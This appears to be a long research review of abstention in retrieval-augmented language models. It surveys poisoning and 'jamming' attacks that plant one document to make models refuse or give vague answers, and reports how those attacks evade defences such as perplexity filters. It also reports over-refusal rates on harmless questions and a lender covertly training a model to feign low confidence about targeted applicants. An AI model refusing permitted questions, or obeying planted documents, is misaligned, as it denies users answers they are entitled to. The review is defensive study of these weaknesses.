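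The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and none of the studies gave a large model GRAB-RAG's paired test. The studies therefore don't show how often a current frontier model would abstain when a consistent falsehood replaces missing evidence. A stronger model knows more facts, so it has more chances to notice a conflict with the evidence, but the GPT-5 results on medical questions show that knowing the answer is not enough.

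### When public chatbots stopped abstaining

Public chatbots changed in the direction we would expect from these experiments. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports audits of ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Responded without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

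The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. Abstentions fell by 31 percentage points. Only about 17 of those points became repeated falsehoods, which nearly doubled and are the headline finding. The other 14 became responses that did not repeat the claim.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how bad an abstention is. Following Chow, let a wrong answer carry a penalty of 1, an abstention a penalty of c, and any other response no penalty. The average penalty was 0.18 + 0.31c in 2024 and 0.35 in 2025. The newer chatbots do better only if c is above 0.55, meaning that an abstention is more than half as bad as repeating a falsehood. Few people would judge abstentions that harshly for medical advice or election news, though some might for celebrity gossip.

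NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search. Chatbots that had cited the limits of their training data began to search the web, where they treated unreliable sources as credible. Some belonged to networks that hostile actors, including Russian disinformation operations, had set up to spread false claims. This fits the finding by Joren and colleagues that models abstain less once they have retrieved text.

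The audits can't prove that search was the cause, because the companies also changed their models in other ways during the year. The prompts concerned topics on which false claims were circulating, so the 35% is not an error rate for everyday use. The figures are also more than a year old, and the companies have since updated or replaced the products tested.

When someone asks a chatbot about a false rumour, a correction backed by good evidence is more useful than an abstention, which teaches them nothing and may leave them believing the rumour. A chatbot that can search the web is better able to find that evidence. GRAB-RAG counts any answer to a misleading case as a failure, even a correct one. That is reasonable for a model that has only five passages and must rely on them, but it would be the wrong way to score a chatbot that could search for more evidence.

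When a chatbot abstains, some of its users may turn to a worse source. In a test by NPR in August 2026, search results failed more often than chatbots did.

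## Can an attacker make a model abstain when it should answer?

An attacker may want a model to abstain. A business owner may want an AI summary to leave out bad reviews, and someone with a criminal record may want questions about it to go unanswered. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, give examples like these and point out that a forced abstention is harder to notice than a false answer. "I don't know" contains no claim to fact-check, and language models often give that reply even when no one is attacking them.

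The more cautious a model is, the easier it is for an attacker to make it abstain. Suppose a model answers only when it estimates at least a 0.80 probability that its answer is right, and its current estimate is 0.90. An attacker must lower that estimate by just over 0.10 to force an abstention, but must raise the estimate for some wrong answer from 0.10 or less to 0.80 to force a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.88 makes a wrong answer slightly harder to force, but reduces the drop needed for an abstention to just over 0.02.

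A forged passage that contradicts the genuine ones can also be enough to make the model abstain, even if the model doesn't accept any particular false claim as true. Fasolino's model behaved roughly this way, abstaining more often as the number of altered passages rose.

### One added document

Shafran and colleagues call their attack *jamming*. The attacker can add one document to the corpus, edit it repeatedly, and query the system to see how it replies, but can't change or remove anyone else's documents. The attacker knows the exact question the victim will ask but not which models the system uses.

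The experiments covered six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. The system retrieved five documents per question. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it, rightly or wrongly, before the attacker added a document but not afterwards. The attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the retriever and the kind of reply the attacker wanted. Some of these replies were abstentions based on a stated lack of information, and others were safety refusals, even though the questions were harmless.

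The attack succeeded even though most of the retrieved documents were genuine. The retriever returned the added document for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for any other test question, so an operator who spot-checked other questions would have found nothing wrong.

Llama-2-7B was among the easiest models to jam (58 to 72%), and Mistral-7B was among the hardest (28 to 45%). Llama-2-7B also had the best overall score of the three models that Shafran and colleagues compared on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness. They suggest that a model that strongly tends to avoid unsafe replies is easier to push into refusing. Three models are too few to establish this, and their rankings on other safety benchmarks did not match their ranking by vulnerability.

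The added documents were easy to detect. Their average *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. Other defences had mixed results:

| Defence | Effect on jamming |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | fell to between 2% and 16% |
| Retrieve ten documents instead of five | fell from 66% to 51% (Llama-2-7B) and from 39% to 26% (Vicuna-7B) |
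| SecAlign, training against hidden instructions | fell to between 5% and 20% |
| StruQ, another such training method | rose in eight of nine comparisons |

The last two rows are based on only 20 questions. Even without an attack, between 5% and 14% of reworded questions went unanswered when the original wording had received an answer.

Documents prepared against one small model blocked answers to at most 13% of questions on eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker needed repeated access to the target system to block more.

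### Stronger models and safety training

A newer attack doesn't have that requirement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, prepared one document per question using a different model and never queried the target. Their attack exploits safety training by making a harmless question seem unsafe to answer. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, had also used safety training to stop models from answering, but with a cruder method. The table shows how often each attack stopped three models from answering on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues ran these tests and excluded questions the models failed to answer without an attack.

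| Attack | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming, 2024 | 63.7% | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Cruder safety attack, 2025 | 74.8% | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| Newer safety attack, 2026 | 61.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% |

The older attacks mostly failed on the stronger models, but the new one worked. It made GPT-5.2 abstain on 68.5% of MS MARCO questions and 94.5% of HotpotQA questions. Li and colleagues attribute this success to similarities in how developers train models, which lead different models to refuse the same kinds of content. A document that makes one model abstain is therefore likely to make others abstain too.

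The attack failed mainly when the retriever did not return the added document. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned it for 82.4% of questions, and it made GPT-5.2 abstain in roughly 93% of those cases. Retrieving more documents did not weaken the attack and sometimes raised its success rate. None of the six defences worked consistently. Rewording the question reduced the success rate the most, from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS MARCO, but had almost no effect on the other two question sets.

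An attacker may not need a separate document for each question either. Suo and colleagues made GPT-4 abstain on 78.9% of their HotpotQA questions by adding fewer documents than there were questions, although their attacker had full access to the retriever. Their method worked poorly on the newer models in the table, and Li and colleagues used one document per question, so it is unclear whether an attacker could make a recent model abstain with fewer documents than questions.

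Retrieved text can also trigger a safety refusal by accident. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models harmless questions and supplied passages that often included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of these questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. An operator can't correct such refusals by adjusting a confidence threshold, because they don't come from doubt about the answer. Maskey and colleagues cut Llama's refusal rate to 4.3% by shifting its internal activations, but they chose the settings using part of the test data, so the improvement may be smaller on other data.

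### Vague answers that no one counts as refusals

An operator who counts abstentions and refusals might detect an attack from a sudden rise. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a less visible result, the *soft failure*, in which the system replies fluently and on topic but doesn't commit to an answer. For example, a system asked who sang "I'm gonna run away from you" might reply that sources link several artists to the song and disagree about which came first. In one case from the study, the reply mentioned the right answer, Bass Lake, but only among invented alternatives.

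The attacker again added one document per question and saw only the system's replies. GPT-4.1 mini graded how useful each reply was, which separated soft failures from explicit refusals. With Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, 92.3% of replies became soft failures and 1.0% became explicit refusals, so an operator who counted only refusals would have missed almost all the lost answers. Across three older models and three question sets, soft failures ranged from 80% to 98%. A standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals.

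The measures from the first section can miss soft failures too. If an attacker made the system vague on question 1 of the ten-question example, it would still appear to answer six of the ten questions. A grader that only searched for the right name could mark the vague reply correct, and selective risk would stay at 33%.

Grading usefulness solves this problem, but the results depend on the grader. GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies and also helped write the attack documents, so the same notion of a vague reply might have shaped both. Four graduate students who graded 50 replies from each question set found soft-failure rates within 2.5 points of the model's, which makes a large bias unlikely. But in a separate check, four grading models gave rates from 80.8% to 90.9% on the same task. An operator also can't treat every hedged reply as a failure, because explaining a disagreement is the right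 response when reliable sources disagree.

Documents that Zhang and colleagues prepared against Llama-2-7B also worked on other companies' models, causing soft failures in 67.0% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini, 71.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Checking perplexity, which had exposed the 2024 jamming documents, was little better than guessing at detecting these documents on Natural Questions (AUROC 0.55). On financial questions, the attack documents tended to have lower perplexity than genuine ones.

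Counting every response that contains the attacker's false answer as a success can also overstate an attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) checked 20 responses that contained the false answer only with a defence switched on. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. Some of the defences they tested abstain whenever the retrieved documents look suspicious, so a low count of forced answers could hide many forced abstentions. Voting across passages involves a similar trade-off, which the next section covers.

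### Abstaining when the documents are merely irrelevant

Poor search results can make a model abstain even without an attacker. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) first had models answer each question repeatedly without documents, to find out which questions they could answer unaided. They then supplied ten passages and measured how often the models abstained on questions they should have been able to answer.

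Qwen2.5-7B never abstained on these questions when it had no passages, but it abstained on 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages. Replacing one of those with a relevant passage brought the rate back to zero. To exploit this weakness, an attacker would therefore have to keep every relevant passage out of the results, which is harder than adding one document.

These abstentions are mistakes if the operator allows the model to answer from memory. If the model must rely only on the documents, abstaining is correct, as it was when Fasolino's model declined every question that came with off-topic passages.

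Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could help. *R-tuning* trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has answered wrongly. *In-context fine-tuning* puts passages in the training examples. In one version the passages are all irrelevant, and the model learns to answer when it can answer correctly and abstain otherwise. In another they are all relevant, and the model learns to always answer.

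| Training | Needless abstention, ten irrelevant passages | Needless abstention, one relevant passage | Correct abstention, ten irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0% | 25.7% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 6.6% | 65.1% |
| With irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 17.1% | 54.1% |
| With relevant passages | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows how often the model abstained on questions it couldn't answer from memory. R-tuning greatly increased these correct abstentions, but it also nearly doubled the needless ones. After R-tuning, the model abstained on about two thirds of questions whether or not it could answer them from memory, so it had mostly learned to abstain more often and had learned little about when to abstain.

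When the search failed, training with irrelevant passages worked better, raising the share of questions that ended in a right answer or a correct abstention from 29.0% to 62.0%. But when the model had one relevant passage, that share fell from 86.3% to 78.7%, partly because the model now abstained despite having the evidence it needed. Training with relevant passages eliminated needless abstention only because the model stopped abstaining altogether.

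Zhou and colleagues also tried estimating whether the model knew the answer before deciding how to use the passages. For the model trained with irrelevant passages, this cut needless abstention to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a simple confidence threshold. The test used ten irrelevant passages, so the model could safely trust its memory. If a passage corrects something the model remembers wrongly, the same preference for memory could preserve the mistake.

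### When the operator wants the abstention

The operator can make a model abstain without tampering with any documents. For example, the lender from the first section trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for applicants the lender wants to turn away.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this on loan repayment data. They targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 60%, while its predictions for them stayed 93.7% accurate. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before and 91.8% afterwards, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the attack.

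A calibration audit can catch this because the model is right far more often than its reported confidence implies. The group was so small that the overall expected calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but in the confidence bin where the lender had put the group, the gap between accuracy and confidence was 11.4%. The audit therefore checks each bin separately.

The lender may not want to reveal its model to an auditor. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about it. The audit, called Confidential Guardian, has four steps:

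1. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which prevents it from substituting another model during the audit. The auditor supplies labelled reference examples.
2. For each example, the lender proves that the prediction and confidence came from the committed model.
3. The protocol sorts the hidden results into bins and adds up the confidence and the number of correct predictions in each.
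4. The lender proves whether the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The proof is necessary because the lender could otherwise invent well-calibrated scores for the audit. The calibration test is also necessary, because even with the proof, the lender could honestly run a model that it had trained to be unsure about certain people.

The audit can still miss the abuse if the reference examples include too few people from the targeted group. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. The time needed for the proof also rises steeply with model size. It took 0.42 seconds per example for the small loan model but 333 seconds for an image classifier. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take almost four days, and language models are usually far larger than that classifier.

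In a RAG system, the audit would also leave the retrieved documents unchecked. The proof shows that a particular model produced a particular confidence from a particular input, which includes those documents. If an outsider jams the system with a forged document, the model may compute its low confidence correctly, and the proof would be valid. A model could also pass a calibration test on genuine documents and still be easy to make abstain with forged ones.

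A dishonest operator could exploit the same gap by leaving the model unchanged and giving it irrelevant or contradictory documents for questions from people the operator wants to turn away. To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the operator searched an agreed collection of documents with an agreed retriever. Someone would still have to check whether the documents were true.

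## Which defences make the decision to abstain harder to control?

An operator can't stop strangers from writing documents, but can choose what the system checks before it answers. Most defences use one of three checks, each with a different weakness: whether the answer follows from the retrieved text, whether it agrees with the model's memory, or whether separate sources agree on it.

| Check | To force a wrong answer, an adversary needs | To force an abstention, an adversary needs |
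|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the evidence | one clear, consistent false passage | a passage that makes the evidence contradictory |
| Answer agrees with memory | a falsehood that the model already believes, or a subject it knows nothing about | a passage that contradicts what the model remembers |
| Separate sources agree | enough passages to outvote the honest ones | enough passages to narrow the lead |

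### Changing the names to test the answer

A model may seem to answer from a passage when it is really drawing on memory. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, use the question of what position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says that he spent much of his career as a winger but doesn't mention that season. Their method tests whether "winger" really comes from the text:

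1. Software finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and the passages.
2. It replaces each name throughout with an invented one of the same type, such as "Elian Voss" for Bale, and shifts the dates by up to ten years. Doing this three times with different names gives three "twin worlds".
3. The model answers the original question and the three altered ones.
4. Software changes any invented names in the answers back, and another model judges whether each answer matches the original.
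5. The system answers if at least two of the three match, and otherwise abstains.

In Bale's case, one twin world produced "winger" and the other two produced "no information", so the system abstained.

The names must be invented because real ones have their own associations. With invented names, GPT-5.1's answers matched 80.4% of the time when the passages supported the answer and 21.5% when they only mentioned the right people and places. With other real names, the rates were 68.7% and 47.5%, making the two cases much harder to distinguish.

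The main test of abstention used 2,000 questions from the FaithEval benchmark, each paired with a passage that lacked the answer. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 abstained on these and on two sets of questions it should have answered.

| Method | FaithEval (should abstain) | MIRAGE (should answer) | HotpotQA (should answer) | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.6 seconds |
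| Sufficiency check | 70.7% | 49.6% | 14.3% | 17.9 seconds |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.8 seconds |

Twin Worlds matched the sufficiency check on missing evidence without the check's needless abstentions. However, it may lose more answers than the table indicates. On a sample of 200 questions from MIRAGE and HotpotQA, Twin Worlds agreed with human judges on only 86% of the questions that the judges considered answerable. This implies that it abstained needlessly on about 14% of them, which is hard to reconcile with rates below 1%.

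Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which the sufficiency check gave a high score and repeated samples of the model's answer agreed. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of these, and the sufficiency check on 11%. A large gap was almost inevitable because they chose questions that had misled the other methods, but the result shows that Twin Worlds catches errors those methods miss.

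A coherent forgery could pass Twin Worlds easily, because the method tests whether the text determines the answer, and in a good forgery it does. For example, the altered biography credits Anne Archer with Tami Lynn's song. In a twin world, the biography credits Elian Voss, and a model that follows the text answers "Elian Voss". Software changes this back to "Anne Archer", which matches the original answer. If the same thing happens in the other two worlds, all the answers agree and the system answers "Anne Archer".

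Nguyen and colleagues used only FaithEval's unanswerable questions, not its misleading contexts, so the rise from 5.1% to 70.1% is a result about missing evidence. Forced abstention could also be a problem. If the context contains both the genuine and forged biographies, the model may follow the genuine one in some worlds and the forged one in the rest, which would make the system abstain.

### What a classifier learns from its unanswerable examples

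An *answerability readout* checks for support before the model writes anything. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a passage supplies an answer. Training it requires examples of unanswerable questions, and the easiest way to make one is to delete the passage. The alternative is to include a passage on a related subject, such as one about the Eastern Bloc for a question about the Western Bloc.

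In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether deleting or keeping the passages during training still matters after calibration. They trained readouts both ways for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, calibrated all of them on the same labelled examples with real passages, and tested them on new articles from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Keeping the passages improved both AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0), so lower is better. For Qwen, AUROC rose from 0.923 to 0.947 and the Brier score fell from 0.106 to 0.088. For Gemma, AUROC rose from 0.904 to 0.934 and the Brier score fell from 0.121 to 0.099. Calibration could not close the gap because it changes the probabilities but not the order in which the readout ranks the questions.

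When thresholds were chosen to maximise F1, a score for overlap with the reference answer, the better readouts led the systems to keep more right answers but also to answer more unanswerable questions. For Qwen, F1 was 78.7 with the readout trained on deleted passages, 82.7 with the other readout and 81.5 with no readout. The difference between 82.7 and 81.5 is small enough to be chance.

The advantage also depended on the type of classifier and the model layer it read, and some combinations favoured deleted passages. On another dataset, RepLiQA, a classifier that only counted the words in the question and passage made better decisions than the readouts. An operator considering a readout should therefore test it on realistic passages and compare it with a baseline as simple as that word-counting classifier.

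Even a perfect readout would accept the forged biography, just as a sufficiency check would. An operator could train the readout to reject forged passages, but it would then have to find some trace of the forgery in the text. Training on one kind of unanswerable passage did not fully prepare the readouts for another, so training on known forgeries may not prepare them for new ones.

### Checking against memory

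A model's memory is a source of evidence that the adversary did not write, but models don't reliably use it on their own. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested fifteen systems on questions they had answered correctly without documents, and measured how often they switched to a false answer that the evidence supported. Compared with a softer instruction, a strict instruction about which source takes priority raised this rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average. The rate was highest when the false evidence came at the end of the context.

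The operator can instead compare the two answers explicitly, as GRAB-RAG's memory cross-checks did, though they lost many right answers. A less drastic option is to have the model reconcile its memory with the documents. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence, AstuteRAG, with Mistral-7B and one hostile passage in ten. On Natural Questions, it cut the share of questions that received the attacker's answer from 40% to 10%. But the test questions came from public datasets, and a model is more likely to remember the answers to those than to questions about a company's private documents or yesterday's news.

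### Answering from each passage separately

Agreement between sources can support a guarantee that holds whatever a hostile passage says, as long as few passages are hostile. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first such defence for RAG. The model reads each retrieved passage separately and either answers from it or replies "I don't know", so a hostile passage can corrupt only the model's response to that passage. For multiple-choice questions, the system then picks the option with the most votes.

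Short answers are harder to count because differently worded answers, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per passage, so one hostile passage can raise a keyword's count by only one. It keeps the keywords that appear in the answers from enough passages, and the model answers the question using only those keywords.

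This makes it possible to check every attack at once. For a given number of hostile passages, some keywords survive whatever the attacker does, some never survive, and the attacker can decide whether the rest do. Xiang and colleagues ran the model on every possible set of surviving keywords and certified a question only if every response contained the right answer.

The table shows the results for Mistral-7B with ten passages, using keywords for the short answers. Each set has 100 questions.

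| Questions | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy, one hostile passage | Measured accuracy under a poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | – |
| Recent news, short answers | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% | 64% |

Without the defence, accuracy under the same attack was 16% on the news questions and 41% on Natural Questions. With Llama-2-7B and with a second way of combining short answers, certified accuracy stayed between 69% and 71% on multiple choice and between 26% and 38% on short answers.

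Measured accuracy covers only the attack the researchers tried. Certified accuracy covers every possible passage but counts a question as lost whenever the proof fails, so accuracy under the worst real attack lies between the two. On certified questions, the response must contain the right answer whatever a single hostile passage says, so that passage can't force an abstention either.

Computing the certificate requires the honest passages and the right answers, so it applies to test questions. An operator can't use it to check whether the answer to a live question is safe.

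RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in Xiang and colleagues' tests. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object that running the model once per passage often takes too much computation, and that the retriever has to find enough passages that each answer the question alone. Results on HotpotQA, where questions often need facts from two passages, support the second objection. In Quan and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 73% for ordinary RAG.

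### How large a lead is enough?

A system that can abstain could also require a clear lead before it answers. Suppose the retriever always returns n passages, and each one votes for an answer or abstains. At most k of them are hostile, and each hostile passage replaces an honest one. The *clean vote* is the vote that would have resulted if no passage had been replaced.

The most a hostile passage can do is take a vote from the leading answer and give it to a rival, which narrows the lead by 2. Together, k hostile passages can change the lead by at most 2k. This suggests a rule:

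answer only if the leading answer is more than 2k votes ahead of every rival

If the system answers only when the observed lead is more than 2k, it can never give an answer that lost or tied the clean vote, because undoing the attack would still leave the same answer ahead. To force an abstention, the adversary has to reduce the lead to 2k or less. It can't do this if the clean lead was more than 4k, because the attack can reduce the lead by at most 2k.

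Take ten passages with a clean vote of 8 to 1 and one abstention, so the lead is 7.

| Hostile passages allowed for and present (k) | Lead needed | Worst vote | Worst lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 2 | 7 to 2 | 5 | answer |
| 2 | more than 4 | 6 to 3 | 3 | abstain |
| 3 | more than 6 | 5 to 4 | 1 | abstain |

Under the rule, one hostile passage doesn't change the result, because the lead of 7 is more than 4k = 4. Two can force an abstention, because 7 is not more than 8, but they can't force a wrong answer if the clean winner was right. If the operator allows for four hostile passages, the system needs a lead of more than 8, so it abstains on this question even without an attack.

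With two hostile passages, a 6 to 3 vote could have been 8 to 1 or 4 to 5 without the attack. A majority vote still gives the right answer in the first case, but in the second the adversary has reversed the outcome. The operator sees the same count either way, so a rule based only on the count can avoid the wrong answer in the second case only by abstaining needlessly in the first.

Like the enlarged conformal sets described earlier, this rule is safe because it allows for the worst change within an assumed limit, but that allowance also makes the rule hard to satisfy. The lead can't be larger than the number of passages, so full protection against k hostile passages requires at least 4k + 1 passages. With ten passages, the system can resist both attacks only if at most two passages are hostile and the clean vote is nearly unanimous.

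Questions about obscure facts are the worst affected. With k = 1, the system gives an answer only if at least three passages support it. If only one page on the web names the singer of a forgotten song, the vote is 1 to 0 and the system always abstains.

The proof also requires a fixed procedure for deciding which answers are the same. If a language model reads all the answers together and groups them, text from one hostile passage could influence how it counts the others.

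### Using agreement to choose what the model reads

Two other defences use agreement to select passages, then let the model read the selected passages together. This avoids the main weakness of voting, which is handling questions that need facts from several passages.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) first has the model answer from each passage separately. A contradiction detector then compares every pair of answers, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one whose passages rank higher in the search results.

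If at most a fifth of the passages are hostile and the detector makes few enough errors, the chance of selecting a hostile passage provably falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. A perfect detector would remove every hostile passage as long as fewer than half were hostile.

The theorem holds only if the detector makes few errors. With ten passages, two of them hostile, the detector must report false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of honest pairs. At that limit, it can miss no more than about 14% of the contradictions between honest and hostile answers. With 20 passages and the same share of hostile ones, the limit on false contradictions falls to about 3%. The detector in the experiments was wrong about 9% of the time on an ordinary benchmark and 30% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. These results make it doubtful that the theorem's conditions hold, although the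 benchmarks don't measure exactly the errors it limits.

The proof also assumes that the adversary is promoting a specific answer, which will contradict the honest ones. But a document designed to force abstention may produce only "I don't know" when the model reads it alone. That reply need not contradict anything, so the document could be selected and then affect the model when it reads all the selected passages together. If the defence used voting instead, the document would affect only its own vote.

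RAGSentinel, a defence by Quan and colleagues, compares passages without generating answers from them. A separate encoder model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the change in its activations represents what that passage adds. RAGSentinel subtracts the average change from each, which mostly removes the effect of the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages, and discards the outliers. At most half of the passages reach the model that writes the answer.

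The guarantee requires that fewer than half of the passages are hostile, the honest ones form a cluster, and the hostile ones lie outside it. An operator can't verify the last two conditions on a live question without knowing which passages are honest. The experiments also kept the encoder hidden from the attacker.

The table gives Quan and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B with one hostile passage in ten. The first number in each cell is the share of right answers, and the second is the share of answers the attacker wanted.

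| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53%, 40% | 38%, 60% | 59%, 34% |
| AstuteRAG (memory) | 70%, 10% | 67%, 17% | 81%, 12% |
| RobustRAG (separate answers) | 69%, 11% | 57%, 30% | 87%, 3% |
| RAGSentinel (outlier removal) | 63%, 4% | 63%, 9% | 77%, 5% |

RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer least often on two of the three datasets, but it never gave the most correct answers. On Natural Questions, 33% of its responses were neither correct nor the attacker's, compared with 20% for RobustRAG. Quan and colleagues did not report how many of these were abstentions, so RAGSentinel's lower attack success rate may partly reflect questions it could no longer answer correctly.

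RAGSentinel also weakened as hostile passages became more common. When two in ten passages were hostile, the attacker succeeded on fewer than 14% of questions in each set, but when four or more were hostile, the attacker's answers outnumbered the right ones.

### Ten passages may not be ten sources

All of these guarantees hold only for a limited number of hostile passages, but one author can publish many pages. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five documents aimed at a single question to each of two scientific collections, where they made up only 0.10% and 0.14% of the documents. With a retriever that combined two standard methods, the five documents took an average of 5.0 of the top ten places in one collection and 4.2 in the other.

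Five such documents could turn the clean vote of 8 to 1 into 3 to 6. An operator who had allowed for one hostile passage would require a lead of more than 2, so the system would give the false answer, which leads by 3. The proof would still be correct, but it assumes at most k hostile passages, and the operator set k to 1 when there were five.

The collections had only a few thousand documents each, and the attacker in the main test knew the whole question. But on long questions, an attacker who knew about 20% of the important words still got a document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. Commercial search engines use many other signals to rank pages, so the rates on the open web could be quite different.

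Retrieval filters could reduce the number of hostile passages before a vote. Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two methods. One splits each document into fragments and averages their representations, which dilutes a hostile fragment. The other masks short stretches of text to find documents whose ranking depends on a few words. Both reduced how often retrievers returned hostile documents. Sung and colleagues found that a simpler filter, based on how many of the question's words a document contains, could block their most direct attack but could also make ordinary search results much worse.

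Honest sources can also make the same mistake. Suppose that each of ten sources has a 20% chance of making it. If they work independently, the chance that eight or more make it is about 1 in 13,000, but if all ten copy one article, the chance is 1 in 5, and the vote is 10 to 0 whether the article is right or wrong. An adversary who gets a falsehood into an article that others copy may need to control only one page.

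The operator could give each original source one vote. If five of the eight passages in the example copy one article, the vote becomes 4 to 1. With k = 1, the system still answers, but the lead of 3 no longer exceeds 4k, so one hostile source could force an abstention. Finding out who copied whom is harder, since a paraphrase can hide a common origin and one author can run several websites.

Treating agreement as a warning sign doesn't solve this problem. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several passages. It gave false alarms on 13% of ordinary honest results, but on 39% of those in which at least three passages supported the right answer. The 39% figure comes from only 17 questions, tested with three models, but we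 would expect a higher rate because honest agreement and a coordinated attack can look alike in the text.

### Should some sources count for more?

Information about who published a passage could help where the text can't. Shen and colleagues treat a high search ranking as evidence of reliability because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them too. Sung and colleagues' results support the second view for simple retrievers but don't settle the question for the web search engines Shen and colleagues had in mind.

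The voting rule also works when sources have different weights. If the adversary can control sources with a total weight of at most W, the system should answer only when the weighted lead is more than 2W. Giving an official register a weight of 5 helps if the adversary can't alter it. But if the adversary can edit the stored copy, W must be at least 5, and that one source can move the lead by 10.

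Weighting sources by reputation also causes problems when nobody is attacking. A new website or a small local newspaper may be the only source with the right answer, and a system that gives it little weight will abstain or repeat an outdated claim from a better-known source. A source can be reliable on one subject and poor on another, so a single score for each publisher will sometimes be misleading.

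### Handing the question to a person

Unlike a vote, a human reviewer can look for further evidence, for example by telephoning the company concerned or finding the original document. This makes abstention more useful, because the user may still get an answer. But a reviewer who reads only the retrieved passages has the same evidence as the model, and may also believe a well-written biography of Anne Archer.

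Review also takes staff time, and an adversary can increase the amount needed. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions a day and abstains on 5% of them. At four minutes each, the 500 reviews take about 33 hours. An attacker who triples the abstention rate raises this to 100 hours. The operator then has to hire more people, leave users waiting or lower the threshold for answering, and a lower threshold makes wrong answers easier to force.

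Operators can keep the workload manageable by reviewing only the questions where an error would be serious. Choosing these questions by subject is safer than choosing them by the model's confidence, because an adversary who can raise the model's confidence in a false answer could keep that answer away from the reviewer.
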